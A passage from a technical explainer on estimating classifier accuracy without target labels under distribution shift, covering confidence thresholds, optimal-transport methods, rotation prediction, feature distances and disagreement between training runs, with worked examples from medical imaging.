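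The proof requires the distribution within each group to stay the same. Garg and colleagues point out that ATC overestimates accuracy if the invariant feature's range shrinks. Suppose class 1 has values between 1 and 2 at the target, perhaps because the real signs of disease are fainter there. The model is then wrong on every misled example, but only half of these fall below the threshold. With 60% of examples misled, true accuracy is 40%, but ATC's estimate is 70%.

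A milder shrinkage leaves the estimate exact in this example. If the range becomes 1 to 3, the model is wrong on half of the misled examples, and half of them lie below the threshold. The estimate becomes too high once the upper end falls below 2.5, because the shift then removes correct low-confidence predictions that had been offsetting the confident errors.

### Using all the class probabilities

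ATC reduces each prediction to one score and ignores the predicted class, which can also reveal errors. If half of all patches show tumor and the model labels 90% of all patches as tumor, it must be wrong on at least 40% of them, however confident it is. Lu and colleagues call the gap between predicted and true class frequencies pseudo-label shift. On corrupted CIFAR images, average confidence differed more from accuracy when this gap was larger.

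The true class frequencies in the target data are unknown, so Lu and colleagues assume that they equal the source frequencies. Their method, confidence optimal transport (COT), assigns each target input a label so that the labels occur in the source proportions and their average probability under the model is as high as possible. That average is the estimated accuracy. The method is named after optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. In COT, the cost of assigning a label to an input is one minus the label's probability.

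For example, suppose half of the source examples are tumor, and the model gives four target patches tumor probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60. It predicts tumor for all four, with an average confidence of 82.5%. COT must label two of them normal, and the cheapest choice is the last two, whose probabilities of being normal are 0.15 and 0.40. The estimate is

(0.95 + 0.90 + 0.15 + 0.40)/4 = 60%.

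If half of the patches are tumor, the true accuracy is 50%. COT's estimate cannot exceed average confidence, because average confidence uses each input's most probable label without constraining how many inputs receive each label.

A variant called COTT adds a threshold, as in ATC. It runs the same matching on validation data and sets a cost threshold so that the share of examples above it equals the validation error. The share of target inputs above that threshold is the estimated error. Exact matching gets slow for large datasets, so Lu and colleagues split them into batches of at most 10,000, each of which takes about ten seconds. Some of their results, again as MAE in percentage points:

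| Target data | Average confidence | ATC, negative entropy | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, re-collected and sketched | 8.50 | 2.60 | 3.88 | 2.41 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 10.34 | 3.41 | 3.24 | 1.42 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 31.37 | 16.56 | 17.80 | 10.46 |
| Camelyon17, new hospitals | 9.44 | 7.73 | 7.27 | 5.71 |
| Online comments, by group mentioned | 1.54 | 2.30 | 1.23 | 4.68 |

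COTT made the largest difference on new subtypes, where ATC is weakest. It did worst on the online comments, where class frequencies differ between source and target. The assumption of equal frequencies holds on Camelyon17, where classes are balanced, but data from real hospitals will rarely match so well. If 10% of source patches and 30% of target patches show tumor, COT estimates 80% accuracy even for a perfect, fully confident model.

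Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, apply the same idea to radar, where background echoes change and nobody can label new ones quickly. On measured radar data, their two transport methods outperformed the other label-free estimators they tested. Both methods compare the detector's outputs with the class frequencies in its training set, so a change in how often targets appear could make their estimates inaccurate.

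Other methods compute a single number from the prediction matrix, which has one row of class probabilities for each target input. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, argue that a good model's predictions should be confident and also spread over the classes, a property they call dispersity. Their preferred score is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which they divide by √(min(n, K) × n) for n inputs and K classes. Three cases with four inputs and two classes show what it measures:

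| Predictions | Average confidence | Nuclear norm score |
|---|---|---|
| Certain, two inputs in each class | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Certain, all four in one class | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Probability 0.5 for each class, on every input | 0.50 | 0.50 |

MaNo, another matrix score, rescales the raw scores into probabilities, averages their fourth powers and takes the fourth root. Because the result does not depend on which column each probability is in, MaNo gives the first two cases the same value, and Deng and colleagues class it as a confidence score.

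One study compared twelve scores on several image collections, both for judging one model on many datasets and for ranking many models on one dataset. Scores that combine confidence and dispersity generally did best, and the nuclear norm was the most reliable. ATC and the difference of confidences did well on CIFAR-10 and corrupted ImageNet, but less well for some networks on bird photographs and on images with 3D changes.

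These comparisons used R², so they do not give an error in percentage points. Converting a nuclear norm into an accuracy requires datasets with known accuracy, so a norm of 0.71 does not mean 71% accuracy. The combined scores can also be misleading when classes are severely imbalanced, because a correct model's predictions should then be concentrated in a few classes. A ranking of methods across 29 datasets gives a broader comparison.

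### Separate thresholds for each class

A model trained on imbalanced data tends to be overconfident when it predicts a common class and underconfident when it predicts a rare one. One temperature or threshold for all classes cannot correct both. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, therefore fit a separate one for each predicted class. For ATC, the threshold for class j is the value at which

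share of validation inputs predicted as j with confidence above t_j = accuracy among those inputs.

Suppose a model predicts "normal" for 90% of source patches, with 95% accuracy, and "tumor" for the other 10%, with 60% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%. A single confidence threshold could match that figure if 92% of the "normal" predictions and 87% of the "tumor" predictions were above it. If the model predicts "tumor" for half of the target patches, and accuracy and confidence within each predicted class stay the same, the true accuracy is 77.5%. The single threshold gives an estimate of 89.5%, while a separate threshold for each predicted class gives 77.5%.

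Li and colleagues tested this on two sets of small photographs and one of skin lesions, using training data in which some classes were much rarer than others. There were 197 shifts. All but seven were artificial corruptions, and the seven were skin-lesion datasets from other sources. They averaged the errors within each of the three tasks and then across tasks:

| Method | One setting for all classes | One setting per class |
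|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, then average confidence | 7.33 | 7.06 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.40 | 9.76 |
| ATC | 4.38 | 3.50 |
| ATC after temperature scaling | 4.45 | 2.93 |

The thresholded methods gained most. In a harder test, the target contained only the two rarest of ten classes, and the average error fell from 27.0 to 21.7 points. That is still a very large error, although Li and colleagues present the result as robustness to label shift. The error probably remains large because label shift changes how often each prediction is right. In the earlier pneumonia example, 64% of flagged scans were true cases at the source and 80% at the target. Thresholds fitted to source accuracy account for such an increase only to the extent that the model's confidence also rises.

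Class-by-class calibration can also be used to estimate measures other than accuracy, such as sensitivity, the share of true cases that a model finds. Suppose a model flags 20 of 100 patches with an average tumor probability of 0.8, and gives the other 80 an average of 0.05. We would expect 16 tumors among the flagged patches and 4 among the rest, so the estimated sensitivity is 16/20, or 80%. In Li and colleagues' classification tests, using separate settings for each class reduced the average error of sensitivity estimates from 20.4 to 15.0 points. These estimates were still far less precise than their accuracy estimates, though sensitivity often matters more than accuracy in cancer screening.

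Fitting a separate threshold for each class requires enough validation examples from every class. When some classes have too few, Li and colleagues suggest grouping classes of similar size and fitting one threshold per group.

### Models that are confidently wrong

All these estimators can fail when a model makes new mistakes with high confidence. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained five kinds of network to recognize broad categories and tested them on subtypes absent from training. On CIFAR-100 and three collections drawn from ImageNet, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points, but average confidence fell by only 7 to 16.

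On Nonliving-26, for example, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 84.0% on familiar subtypes to 45.3% on new ones, while its average confidence fell from 88.1% to 71.8%. The estimate of its accuracy on new subtypes would be 72% using average confidence and 68% using the difference of confidences.

Su and colleagues then corrupted images of familiar subtypes until the ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it did on new subtypes. Its confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points on the corrupted images and 9.9 on the new subtypes. This helps explain why the estimators do better on corrupted images, since a clear picture of an unfamiliar dog breed may not lower the model's confidence the way a blurred picture of a dog does. An evaluator who tests an estimator only on artificial corruptions will probably overestimate how accurate it is.

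Confidence also became worse at separating right predictions from wrong ones. The probability that a right prediction has higher confidence than a wrong one fell by 0.15 to 0.18 on the same four collections. ATC depends on this ordering, and rescaling the probabilities with one temperature mostly preserves it. Temperature scaling fitted on familiar subtypes reduced the calibration error on new ones by 18% to 57%, but the error was still 8 to 20 points.

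Models were most overconfident on new subtypes of categories that had few subtypes in the training data. They stayed well calibrated on new breeds of dog, a category with 117 training subtypes. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet reduced the gap in calibration error between familiar and new subtypes from 19.2 to 12.8 points in one collection. Before relying on an estimate, evaluators can check how many training subtypes each category has and whether the network was pretrained on ImageNet, although the number of subtypes did not reliably predict which individual category would fail.

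Methods based on the whole prediction matrix detect confident errors only when these errors distort the class frequencies. Suppose a new stain reverses the color cue, so that a model confidently labels every tumor patch normal and every normal patch tumor. If the classes are balanced, its prediction matrix has the same rows as a perfect model's, in a different order. Average confidence, ATC, COT and the nuclear norm therefore give the same result for both models, even though the first has zero accuracy.

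## Estimating accuracy from an auxiliary task

A model's confidence cannot reveal its confident mistakes. A self-supervised auxiliary task provides other evidence, because its labels come from the data themselves. For example, we can rotate a photograph by 90 degrees and have the network predict the rotation. We can therefore measure the network's accuracy on this task on unlabeled target data. To convert that accuracy into an estimate for the main task, we fit a line relating the two accuracies across datasets on which we know both.

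### Rotation prediction

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021), in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, developed this method for image classifiers. The procedure is:

1. Build a network with a shared backbone, which turns an image into features, and two output layers (heads). One head predicts the class and the other predicts a rotation of 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.
2. Train both heads together by minimizing the sum of two losses, the classification loss on the original image and the rotation loss averaged over its four rotated copies.
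3. Make many shifted test sets by editing labeled images in ways that leave the labels intact, and compute both accuracies on each set.
4. Fit the line: classification accuracy = w₁ × rotation accuracy + w₀.
5. Rotate every target image in all four ways, compute the rotation accuracy and read the estimate from the line.

Suppose three edited test sets have rotation accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% and classification accuracies of 94%, 82% and 70%. The line through these points is classification accuracy = 1.2 × rotation accuracy − 14, with both accuracies in percent. A target set of 2,000 images gives 8,000 rotated copies. If the network gets 6,000 of the angles right, its rotation accuracy is 75% and its estimated classification accuracy is 76%.

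Deng and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. For handwritten digits (MNIST), they made 1,000 test sets by placing photographs behind the digits. They made 500 test sets each for the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and for 12 classes from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, using standard corruptions for 75 and random combinations of edits such as sharpening and brightening for the other 425. The correlation between the two accuracies, where 1 means a perfect straight line, was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.88 on COCO, which leaves about 22% of the variance in accuracy on COCO unexplained. The correlation stayed above 0.9 on two datasets with 100 and 200 classes.

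They then applied the lines to six datasets that other researchers had collected:

| Training data | Target data | True accuracy | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SVHN (house numbers) | 23.1% | 24.8% |
| MNIST | USPS (scanned digits) | 65.5% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 (re-collected) | 88.2% | 91.9% |
| COCO | Caltech | 92.6% | 90.7% |
| COCO | Pascal | 86.4% | 89.3% |
| COCO | ImageNet | 87.8% | 91.0% |

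The MAE over all six targets is 4.3 points, but this is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. True accuracy on the three COCO targets varied so little that a constant guess of 89% would have had an MAE of 2.5 points, compared with 2.6 for the line. On CIFAR-10.1, accuracy was 6.6 points lower than on the original test images, but the line predicted a fall of only 2.9. The digit estimates were correctly much lower for SVHN than for USPS, but the USPS estimate was 12 points too low. Using a different network, Garg and colleagues measured an average error of 2.4 points for ATC on these two digit datasets and a third that closely resembles MNIST.

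Accuracy at solving jigsaw puzzles, where a network works out how the pieces of a cut-up image fit together, also correlated with classification accuracy, with correlations above 0.95 on CIFAR-10. Deng and colleagues preferred rotation because training on jigsaws lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 points, while training on rotation left it unchanged. They also tried colorization, where the network restores an image's colors, but removing the colors made classification hard to learn.

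### When the two accuracies separate

The correlation probably arises because both heads use the same features. To tell whether a photograph of a dog is upright, the network has to find the head and legs, which also help to identify a dog. Blur or an unfamiliar background makes these features less reliable, so both heads lose accuracy. Deng and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation.

The method fails if the images have no upright direction. The paper gives balls and airplanes as examples of objects whose rotation even a person may be unable to tell. The tissue patches in Camelyon17 also have no natural top. If the network can only guess the angle, its rotation accuracy is about 25% at every hospital, so the line gives the same estimate for all of them. The method therefore could not have shown that the tumor classifier described earlier was less accurate at one unseen hospital than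 at the other.

A change in class frequencies can also make the estimate wrong. The digits 0, 1 and 8 look much the same upside down. Suppose the network predicts the rotation angle correctly for 50% of the images of these digits and 95% of the others. If the three digits make up 30% of the source data and 60% of the target data, rotation accuracy falls from 81.5% to 68%. With the line from the earlier example, the estimated accuracy falls by 16 points, even if the network classifies each digit as accurately as before.

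The opposite error occurs when a shift makes the classifier less accurate but doesn't change the orientation cues. Suppose the radiologists at a new hospital diagnose pneumonia from fainter signs. The chest X-rays look the same as before, with the shoulders at the top, so rotation accuracy and the estimate stay high while the true accuracy falls. The estimate can also be too high when the labeling stays the same. Adding photographs of blond men to CelebA makes a hair-color classifier less accurate but doesn't change orientation cues such as the eyes being above the mouth.

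### Other scores to fit a line to

The score need not come from a second task. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, used the distance between the source and target features. They took the network's activations just before its output layer and computed their mean μ and covariance Σ on each dataset. The Fréchet distance between the datasets is

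‖μ_S − μ_T‖² + Tr(Σ_S + Σ_T − 2(Σ_S Σ_T)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single feature, this equals the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. A feature that moves from mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5 gives a distance of 4.25.

On synthetic test sets with new backgrounds and random edits, the rank correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91. Deng and Zheng then estimated accuracy on real datasets in two ways, with a line fitted to the distance alone and with a small neural network that also received the feature means and a summary of the covariances:

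| Target data | True accuracy | Line | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 25.5% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| USPS | 64.1% | 50.1% | 64.1% |
| Pascal | 86.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| Caltech | 93.4% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet | 88.8% | 83.2% | 91.8% |

The line underestimated accuracy on Caltech by almost 14 points. Caltech's objects stand out against plain backgrounds, which makes them easy to classify but very different from COCO's crowded scenes. The distance measures how much the features changed, whether or not the change lowers accuracy. The neural network did better, perhaps because some synthetic sets also had plain backgrounds and high accuracy. Both regressions return an estimate even if the target contains none of the training classes, in which case the true accuracy is zero.

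Neighborhood invariance measures how stable a model's predictions are under small changes to the input. In *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022) made ten altered copies of each test input, for example by erasing a patch of an image or rewording a sentence. The input's score is the share of copies that get the most common prediction. If the model classifies seven copies as tumor and three as normal, the score is 0.7. The dataset's score is the average over its inputs.

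Ng and colleagues tested over 3,000 image and text models on more than 100 pairs of training and test domains, and report that their measure beat the alternatives in all but one comparison. In most experiments, they trained some models on partly randomized labels to get a wide enough range of accuracies, which probably made the models easier to rank than well-trained candidates would be. They turned the score into a percentage by fitting a line to other models' scores and accuracies on the same target dataset, which requires target labels.

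Neighborhood invariance measures how stable a model's predictions are, and stable predictions can be wrong. A classifier that calls every patch normal has a perfect score of 1, but its accuracy is 50% when the classes are balanced. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still cites neighborhood invariance as robust under shifts where other methods fail.

### Learning to evaluate new models

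A line fitted for one classifier may not suit another, so each new model needs its own regression. In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) reduce this work with meta-learning, which trains a system on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Their MetaEvaluator is a neural network that takes as input three measures of feature shift, including the Fréchet distance, and a list of numbers describing the model. They train it on a pool of reference models with known accuracies on many shifted datasets. For a new model, they use labeled shifted data to adjust only the numbers that describe it, then estimate the model's accuracy on the unlabeled target.

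On image classifiers, MetaEvaluator's average error was 3.8 points, compared with 11.8 for a separate regression on feature shift, 16.6 for the difference of confidences and 17.5 for ATC. The results were similar for models that translate questions into database queries. ATC did worst here but beat the difference of confidences in other researchers' tests, so the size of MetaEvaluator's advantage may not hold in other settings.

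Its estimates were also more accurate when more of the tested architectures appeared in the reference pool. The average error was 3.1 points when at least three quarters of them did, and 7.5 when fewer than a quarter did. Reducing the range of shifts in the training data to a quarter or less raised the error from 3.1 to 6.8 points.

### Fitting the line on the wrong shifts

All these regressions assume that the relation between score and accuracy is the same on the target as on the datasets used for fitting. Garg and colleagues tested this assumption on BREEDS, using the difference of confidences as the score. They fitted a line on corrupted and re-collected images of familiar subtypes, then applied it to subtypes absent from training. On Living-17, the regression cut the MAE from 24.41 to 13.26 points, while ATC had an MAE of 10.22 without any regression. Their results for all four BREEDS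 datasets, with slightly different figures for Living-17, were:

| New subtypes in | Difference of confidences | With fitted line | ATC, no fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 22.2 | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| Entity-30 | 24.7 | 12.3 | 10.2 |
| Living-17 | 24.3 | 13.7 | 10.1 |
| Nonliving-26 | 29.9 | 18.1 | 19.4 |

The regression roughly halved the error, even though its line was fitted on other kinds of shift. It also beat ATC on Nonliving-26, although the caption to these results describes ATC as better throughout. The two methods differ by less than 4 points on every dataset, which is too small a difference to establish which is better, given that ATC's error on Living-17 was 14.5 points in the main experiments.

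We would expect the remaining error if confidence responds differently to the two kinds of shift. In experiments by Su and colleagues, a ResNet-50's confidence fell only about 57% as far on new subtypes as on corrupted images that reduced its accuracy by the same amount. A line through the source result and the corrupted images would therefore predict only about 57% of the accuracy lost on new subtypes, such as a 20-point drop when accuracy actually fell by 35.

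Evaluators can look for this problem by testing the line on a held-out shift that differs in kind from those used to fit it. Deng and colleagues tested their line on new image edits, such as cutting out patches, and the error was near zero on one edited dataset and 6.4 points on another. Evaluators can learn little from such tests about new subtypes, because an edited photograph of a familiar dog breed still shows that breed.

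### What the methods cost

Rotation prediction requires training the classifier with the second head, so a hospital that has bought a finished model cannot use the method as designed. Training also processes four copies of each image instead of one. Fréchet distance works with an existing model but requires access to its internal features. Neighborhood invariance uses only the predicted classes but requires ten extra predictions per input.

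Preparing the data for the regression takes more work. Deng and colleagues found that their errors stabilized with more than 200 synthetic test sets. Deng and Zheng could fit a line with only 50, but their neural network needed far more. They also needed outlines of the objects in COCO photographs to replace the backgrounds. Pham and colleagues generated 2.5 million images and 3.4 million database questions for an estimated $946. Once they had trained the evaluator, assessing a new model took one or two minutes.

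Synthetic data are useful only if evaluators know which shifts to imitate, and Garg and colleagues argue that they often don't know this before deployment. Some shifts are also hard to imitate. Changing the color of tissue patches could imitate a new stain, but no simple edit turns a common cancer subtype into a rare one. The alternative is to label real shifted datasets, which label-free estimation is supposed to avoid.

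*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* uses a second model trained on much broader data instead of fitting a line. The method combines the classifier's class probabilities with those of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, giving more weight to whichever is more confident. It then scores how well the classifier's probabilities match the combined ones and counts scores below a threshold set on source data as errors. Its MAE averaged 6.53 points, compared with 6.72 for COTT, the thresholded transport method. Replacing CLIP with a similar model, SigLIP, raised the average to 7.32, a larger difference than the method's advantage over COTT.

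## Estimating error from disagreement between two training runs

The methods in the previous section need a fitted line to turn a score into an accuracy. If the same network is trained twice, the rate at which the two resulting models disagree on unlabeled inputs can be used as an estimate of the error, without a fitted line.

### Training the same network twice

A network starts from random weights and sees its training examples in random order, so two runs with different random seeds produce two different classifiers. The procedure is:

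1. Train the network twice on the same labeled data, changing only the random seed.
2. Run both classifiers on the unlabeled target inputs.
3. Report the share of inputs on which their predictions differ as the estimated error.

If two tumor classifiers give different answers on 1,200 of 10,000 unlabeled patches, the estimated error is 12% and the estimated accuracy is 88%.

This estimate can be wrong in either direction. With two classes, the classifiers disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so

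disagreement rate = 2 × (average error − share of inputs that both get wrong).

Suppose each classifier is wrong on 12% of the patches. They disagree on 24% if they have no mistakes in common, and on none if they make all the same mistakes. The disagreement rate equals the 12% error rate only if they share half of their mistakes. With more than two classes, two wrong classifiers can also disagree with each other, so the required overlap is different.

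The method uses only the predicted classes, not the probabilities or the network's weights. However, it requires training the model twice, and a hospital that bought a finished model would have to ask the supplier for a second run.

### Results on familiar data

Madani and colleagues proved bounds in 2004 that relate a classifier's error rate to the rate of disagreement between two runs on independent training sets. In 2020, Nakkiran and Bansal reported that the two rates are nearly equal for neural networks, decision trees and kernel support vector machines, again with separate training sets. Needing a second training set limits the practical use of this approach, because anyone with a second labeled dataset could use it to measure the error directly.

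Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the disagreement rate and the test error rate stay close even when both runs use the same training set. This is surprising, since we might expect two networks that fit the same examples almost perfectly to make nearly the same predictions on new ones. They tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN, and ran smaller experiments with other convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and fully connected networks on MNIST.

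To find out which source of randomness matters, they changed one or two things between the runs at a time. The percentages below are averages over 100 ResNet-18 networks, each trained on 10,000 examples and tested on data from the same distribution:

| What differs between runs | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 disagreement | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6 | 34.8 | 67.9 | 69.5 |
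| Training data only | 34.1 | 35.4 | 68.2 | 69.8 |
| Starting weights only | 33.7 | 30.7 | 68.1 | 59.5 |
| Order of the data only | 33.5 | 30.2 | 67.9 | 58.8 |

When the two runs used separate training data, their disagreement rate was within 2 percentage points of the error. When they used the same data, which is the case that matters in practice, it was about 3 points below the error on CIFAR-10 and 9 points below it on CIFAR-100. Across the ResNet-18 experiments with shared data, the error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate, so a disagreement rate of 10% would suggest an error of 10% to 13%.

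Jiang and colleagues also varied the network's width, learning rate, weight decay, batch size and use of data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). On CIFAR-10, disagreement between runs that differed only in data order tracked the resulting changes in error with an R² of 0.94. Part of this fit came from the large difference between networks trained with and without augmentation, and within each group R² was about 0.73.

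The two rates differed more for fully connected networks trained on all of MNIST, but they were close again when the training set had only 2,000 examples.

### Why disagreement can equal error

The generalization disagreement equality (GDE) is the claim that, for two independent runs h and h′ of the same training procedure,

expected disagreement between h and h′ = expected test error of h.

Nakkiran and Bansal found that disagreement exceeded error on many inputs, error exceeded disagreement on many others, and the differences roughly canceled. This ruled out a simple explanation they had considered, in which every input is either easy or hard, and all runs classify the easy inputs correctly and guess at random on the hard ones. With K classes, a random guess is wrong with probability (K − 1)/K, and two random guesses differ with the same probability, so under that explanation the error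 and disagreement rates would match on every input.

Jiang and colleagues explain the cancellation by the calibration of the ensemble, meaning all the classifiers that the training procedure could produce. Each run casts one vote per input, for the class it predicts. The ensemble's probability for a class is its vote share, the fraction of runs that predict it. The ensemble satisfies class-wise calibration if, for every class k and every vote share q,

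P(correct label is k | vote share of k is q) = q.

Calibration as defined earlier concerns only the predicted class, whereas this condition applies to every class.

The proof that class-wise calibration implies the GDE for two classes starts with all inputs on which a fraction q of runs predict class 1 and the rest predict class 0.

- **Disagreement.** The first run predicts class 1 and the second class 0 with probability q(1 − q), and the reverse is equally likely. The expected disagreement is 2q(1 − q).
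- **Error.** By calibration, a fraction q of these inputs belong to class 1, and a random run is wrong on them with probability 1 − q. The other 1 − q belong to class 0, and a random run is wrong on them with probability q. The expected error is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is also 2q(1 − q).

Among inputs with the same vote share, the correct labels occur in the same proportions as the votes of a random run, so on average a run disagrees with another run as often as it disagrees with the labels. Because this holds at every vote share, the average disagreement rate also equals the average error rate on the whole dataset.

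If 80% of runs predict class 1 and class 1 is correct 80% of the time, error and disagreement are both 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. If class 1 is correct only half the time, error rises to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 50%, but disagreement stays at 32% because the runs' predictions have not changed.

More generally, if class 1 is right a fraction r of the time,

error − disagreement = (q − r)(2q − 1).

Miscalibration therefore distorts the error estimate most where the runs are nearly unanimous. The disagreement and error rates are both 50% when the votes split evenly, whatever the labels are. If all runs predict class 1, disagreement is zero but the error is 1 − r, so this method cannot detect mistakes that every run makes.

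### Calibration pooled over classes

The GDE also follows from a weaker condition, class-aggregated calibration, which pools the classes. Among all pairs of an input and a class in which the class has vote share q, the class must be correct in a fraction q of the pairs.

For example, suppose 80% of runs predict tumor on half of the patches and 80% predict normal on the other half. Suppose also that tumor is correct for 90% of the first half and normal is correct for 70% of the second. Neither class is calibrated, but across both classes, the label predicted by 80% of runs is correct 80% of the time, as required. A random run is wrong on 26% of the first half and 38% of the second, which averages to 32%, the same as the disagreement rate. Jiang and colleagues say in an appendix that the two kinds of calibration are identical when there are two classes. This example shows that they are not,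 but the theorems do not rely on that remark.

The weaker condition is also more realistic. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, calibration varied noticeably between individual classes but was much closer to ideal when pooled across classes.

Kirsch and Gal (2022) give a shorter proof in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. Let S be the vote share of the correct label and T the vote share of the label that a random run predicts. A random run is right with probability S, so the expected error is 1 minus the average of S. A second run agrees with the first with probability T, so the expected disagreement is 1 minus the average of T. Class-aggregated calibration means S and T have the same distribution, so their averages are equal and the expected error equals the expected disagreement.

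The GDE requires only that average error equal average disagreement, so it can hold without calibration. Jiang and colleagues give a two-class example in which 10% of runs predict class 0 on half of the inputs and 20% predict it on the other half. If class 0 is the correct label for 25% of the first half and none of the second, neither vote share is calibrated, yet error and disagreement both average 25%.

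They also show that when calibration is imperfect, expected error and expected disagreement differ by at most the class-aggregated calibration error (CACE). The CACE is the sum, over all vote shares, of the gap between the share and the pooled accuracy at that share, weighted by the number of input-class pairs with that share. The bound is loose. In the example where class 1 has 80% of the votes but is right half the time, the CACE is 0.6, but error and disagreement differ by only 0.18. On CIFAR-10, when only the starting weights varied between runs, the CACE was about 0.10 and the difference was 0.03.

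### What an average over runs leaves out

The GDE describes an average over many training runs, but a hospital uses one particular classifier. Both runs in a pair have the same disagreement rate, so it cannot show which is better. Runs with errors of 22% and 38% would get the same estimate. Differences this large can occur on Camelyon17, given the spread across Koh and colleagues' ten runs.

Runs vary less on familiar data. In the CIFAR-10 experiments above, error and disagreement each had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a single pair gave a reasonable estimate, though averaging several pairs improved it. In one set of CIFAR-10 experiments, Jiang and colleagues found that the gap between error and disagreement, relative to their mean, averaged 11.2% with one pair and 3.4% with four. For an error near 10%, those gaps are about 1.1 points and 0.3 points.

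The theory does not explain why one pair does so well. An ensemble of two classifiers can produce only vote shares of 0%, 50% and 100%, and it was badly calibrated, with a CACE above 0.4. Jiang and colleagues also derive a bound on how much disagreement varies between pairs. Without an assumption about how the runs' mistakes overlap, the bound on the standard deviation is at least 52 points when the average error is 30%. This is uninformative because the standard deviation of a rate between 0 and 100% can never exceed 50 points.

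The estimate also applies to individual runs, not to their combined prediction. In the calibrated example with an 80% vote share, a random run is wrong 32% of the time, but a majority vote is wrong only 20% of the time. The disagreement rate would therefore overestimate the error of several networks combined by majority vote.

### When the target data look different

The proof allows the test data to come from any distribution, provided the ensemble is calibrated on it. To see how the method does under shift, Jiang and colleagues used PACS, a collection of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches that share seven classes. They trained five pairs of ResNet-50 networks on each kind of image and tested them on all four. These networks started from weights already trained on ImageNet. Each cell below gives the average error followed by the average disagreement, in percent:

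| Trained on | Tested on art | Tested on cartoons | Tested on photos | Tested on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 5.2 / 6.9 | 32.3 / 25.2 | 5.1 / 5.9 | 38.7 / 36.4 |
| Cartoons | 25.6 / 25.3 | 3.0 / 3.8 | 13.6 / 13.3 | 26.7 / 24.0 |
| Photos | 33.2 / 26.5 | 67.2 / 21.0 | 2.5 / 3.2 | 71.8 / 25.0 |
| Sketches | 51.9 / 41.4 | 30.6 / 25.6 | 52.0 / 29.1 | 4.4 / 4.6 |

The estimates are very accurate for some shifts, such as when networks trained on cartoons are tested on art or photographs, but useless for others. Networks trained on photographs misclassified 72% of sketches but disagreed on only 25%, so the method would estimate their accuracy at 75% when it was 28%. The disagreement rate on sketches had a standard deviation of 13.5 points, so a single pair could have given a very different estimate.

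Jiang and colleagues say the GDE approximately holds except for the shifts from photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs. The average gap is 4.0 points over the other nine shifts and 12.6 points over all twelve. Nothing in the unlabeled data identifies the three exceptions.

Under shift, the method also overestimated accuracy, the more dangerous mistake, in 11 of 12 cases, because disagreement was lower than the error. When the networks were tested on the kind of image they were trained on, disagreement was slightly higher than the error in all four cases. An evaluator who checked the method only on source data could therefore conclude that it is slightly pessimistic.

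In the worst cases, the bound is too loose to be useful. For networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons, the CACE was 1.07, which allows a gap of 107 percentage points when the largest possible gap is 100. Computing the CACE also requires the target labels.

### The circular use of calibration

Kirsch and Gal object that using calibration to justify the estimate is circular. The GDE is guaranteed to hold on target data if the ensemble is calibrated there, but checking calibration requires target labels, and anyone who has those can measure the error directly. Without them, we have to assume that calibration on the source data carries over. Jiang and colleagues added this point to their paper's caveats after reading a draft of the critique.

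Kirsch and Gal then tested whether calibration carries over to shifted data. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluated them on its test images and on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes. As they added inputs in order of increasing disagreement between the networks, calibration got worse, even on the CIFAR-10 test images, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The same happened with ensembles tested on ImageNet and PACS. The calibration argument is therefore weakest when disagreement is high, which is when an evaluator most needs to know whether the estimate is right.

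Their version of the proof also shows that this method is close to the confidence-based ones. The expected disagreement is the error that the ensemble predicts for itself from its own vote shares. The same mathematics applies to a single network if we draw two labels at random from its class probabilities and compare them. Training a second network provides new evidence only to the extent that the vote shares are better calibrated than a single network's probabilities. Earlier research found that ensembles are usually better calibrated, but this advantage is no guarantee under shift. Kirsch and Gal also note that the negative-entropy version of ATC beat the disagreement estimate in Garg and colleagues' experiments.

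Despite the critique, disagreement may still be useful for reasons the theory misses. As Kirsch and Gal included inputs with more disagreement, the error rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the gap between the two leveled off even though calibration kept getting worse. The calibration errors do not explain this pattern.

### Ranking models without calibration

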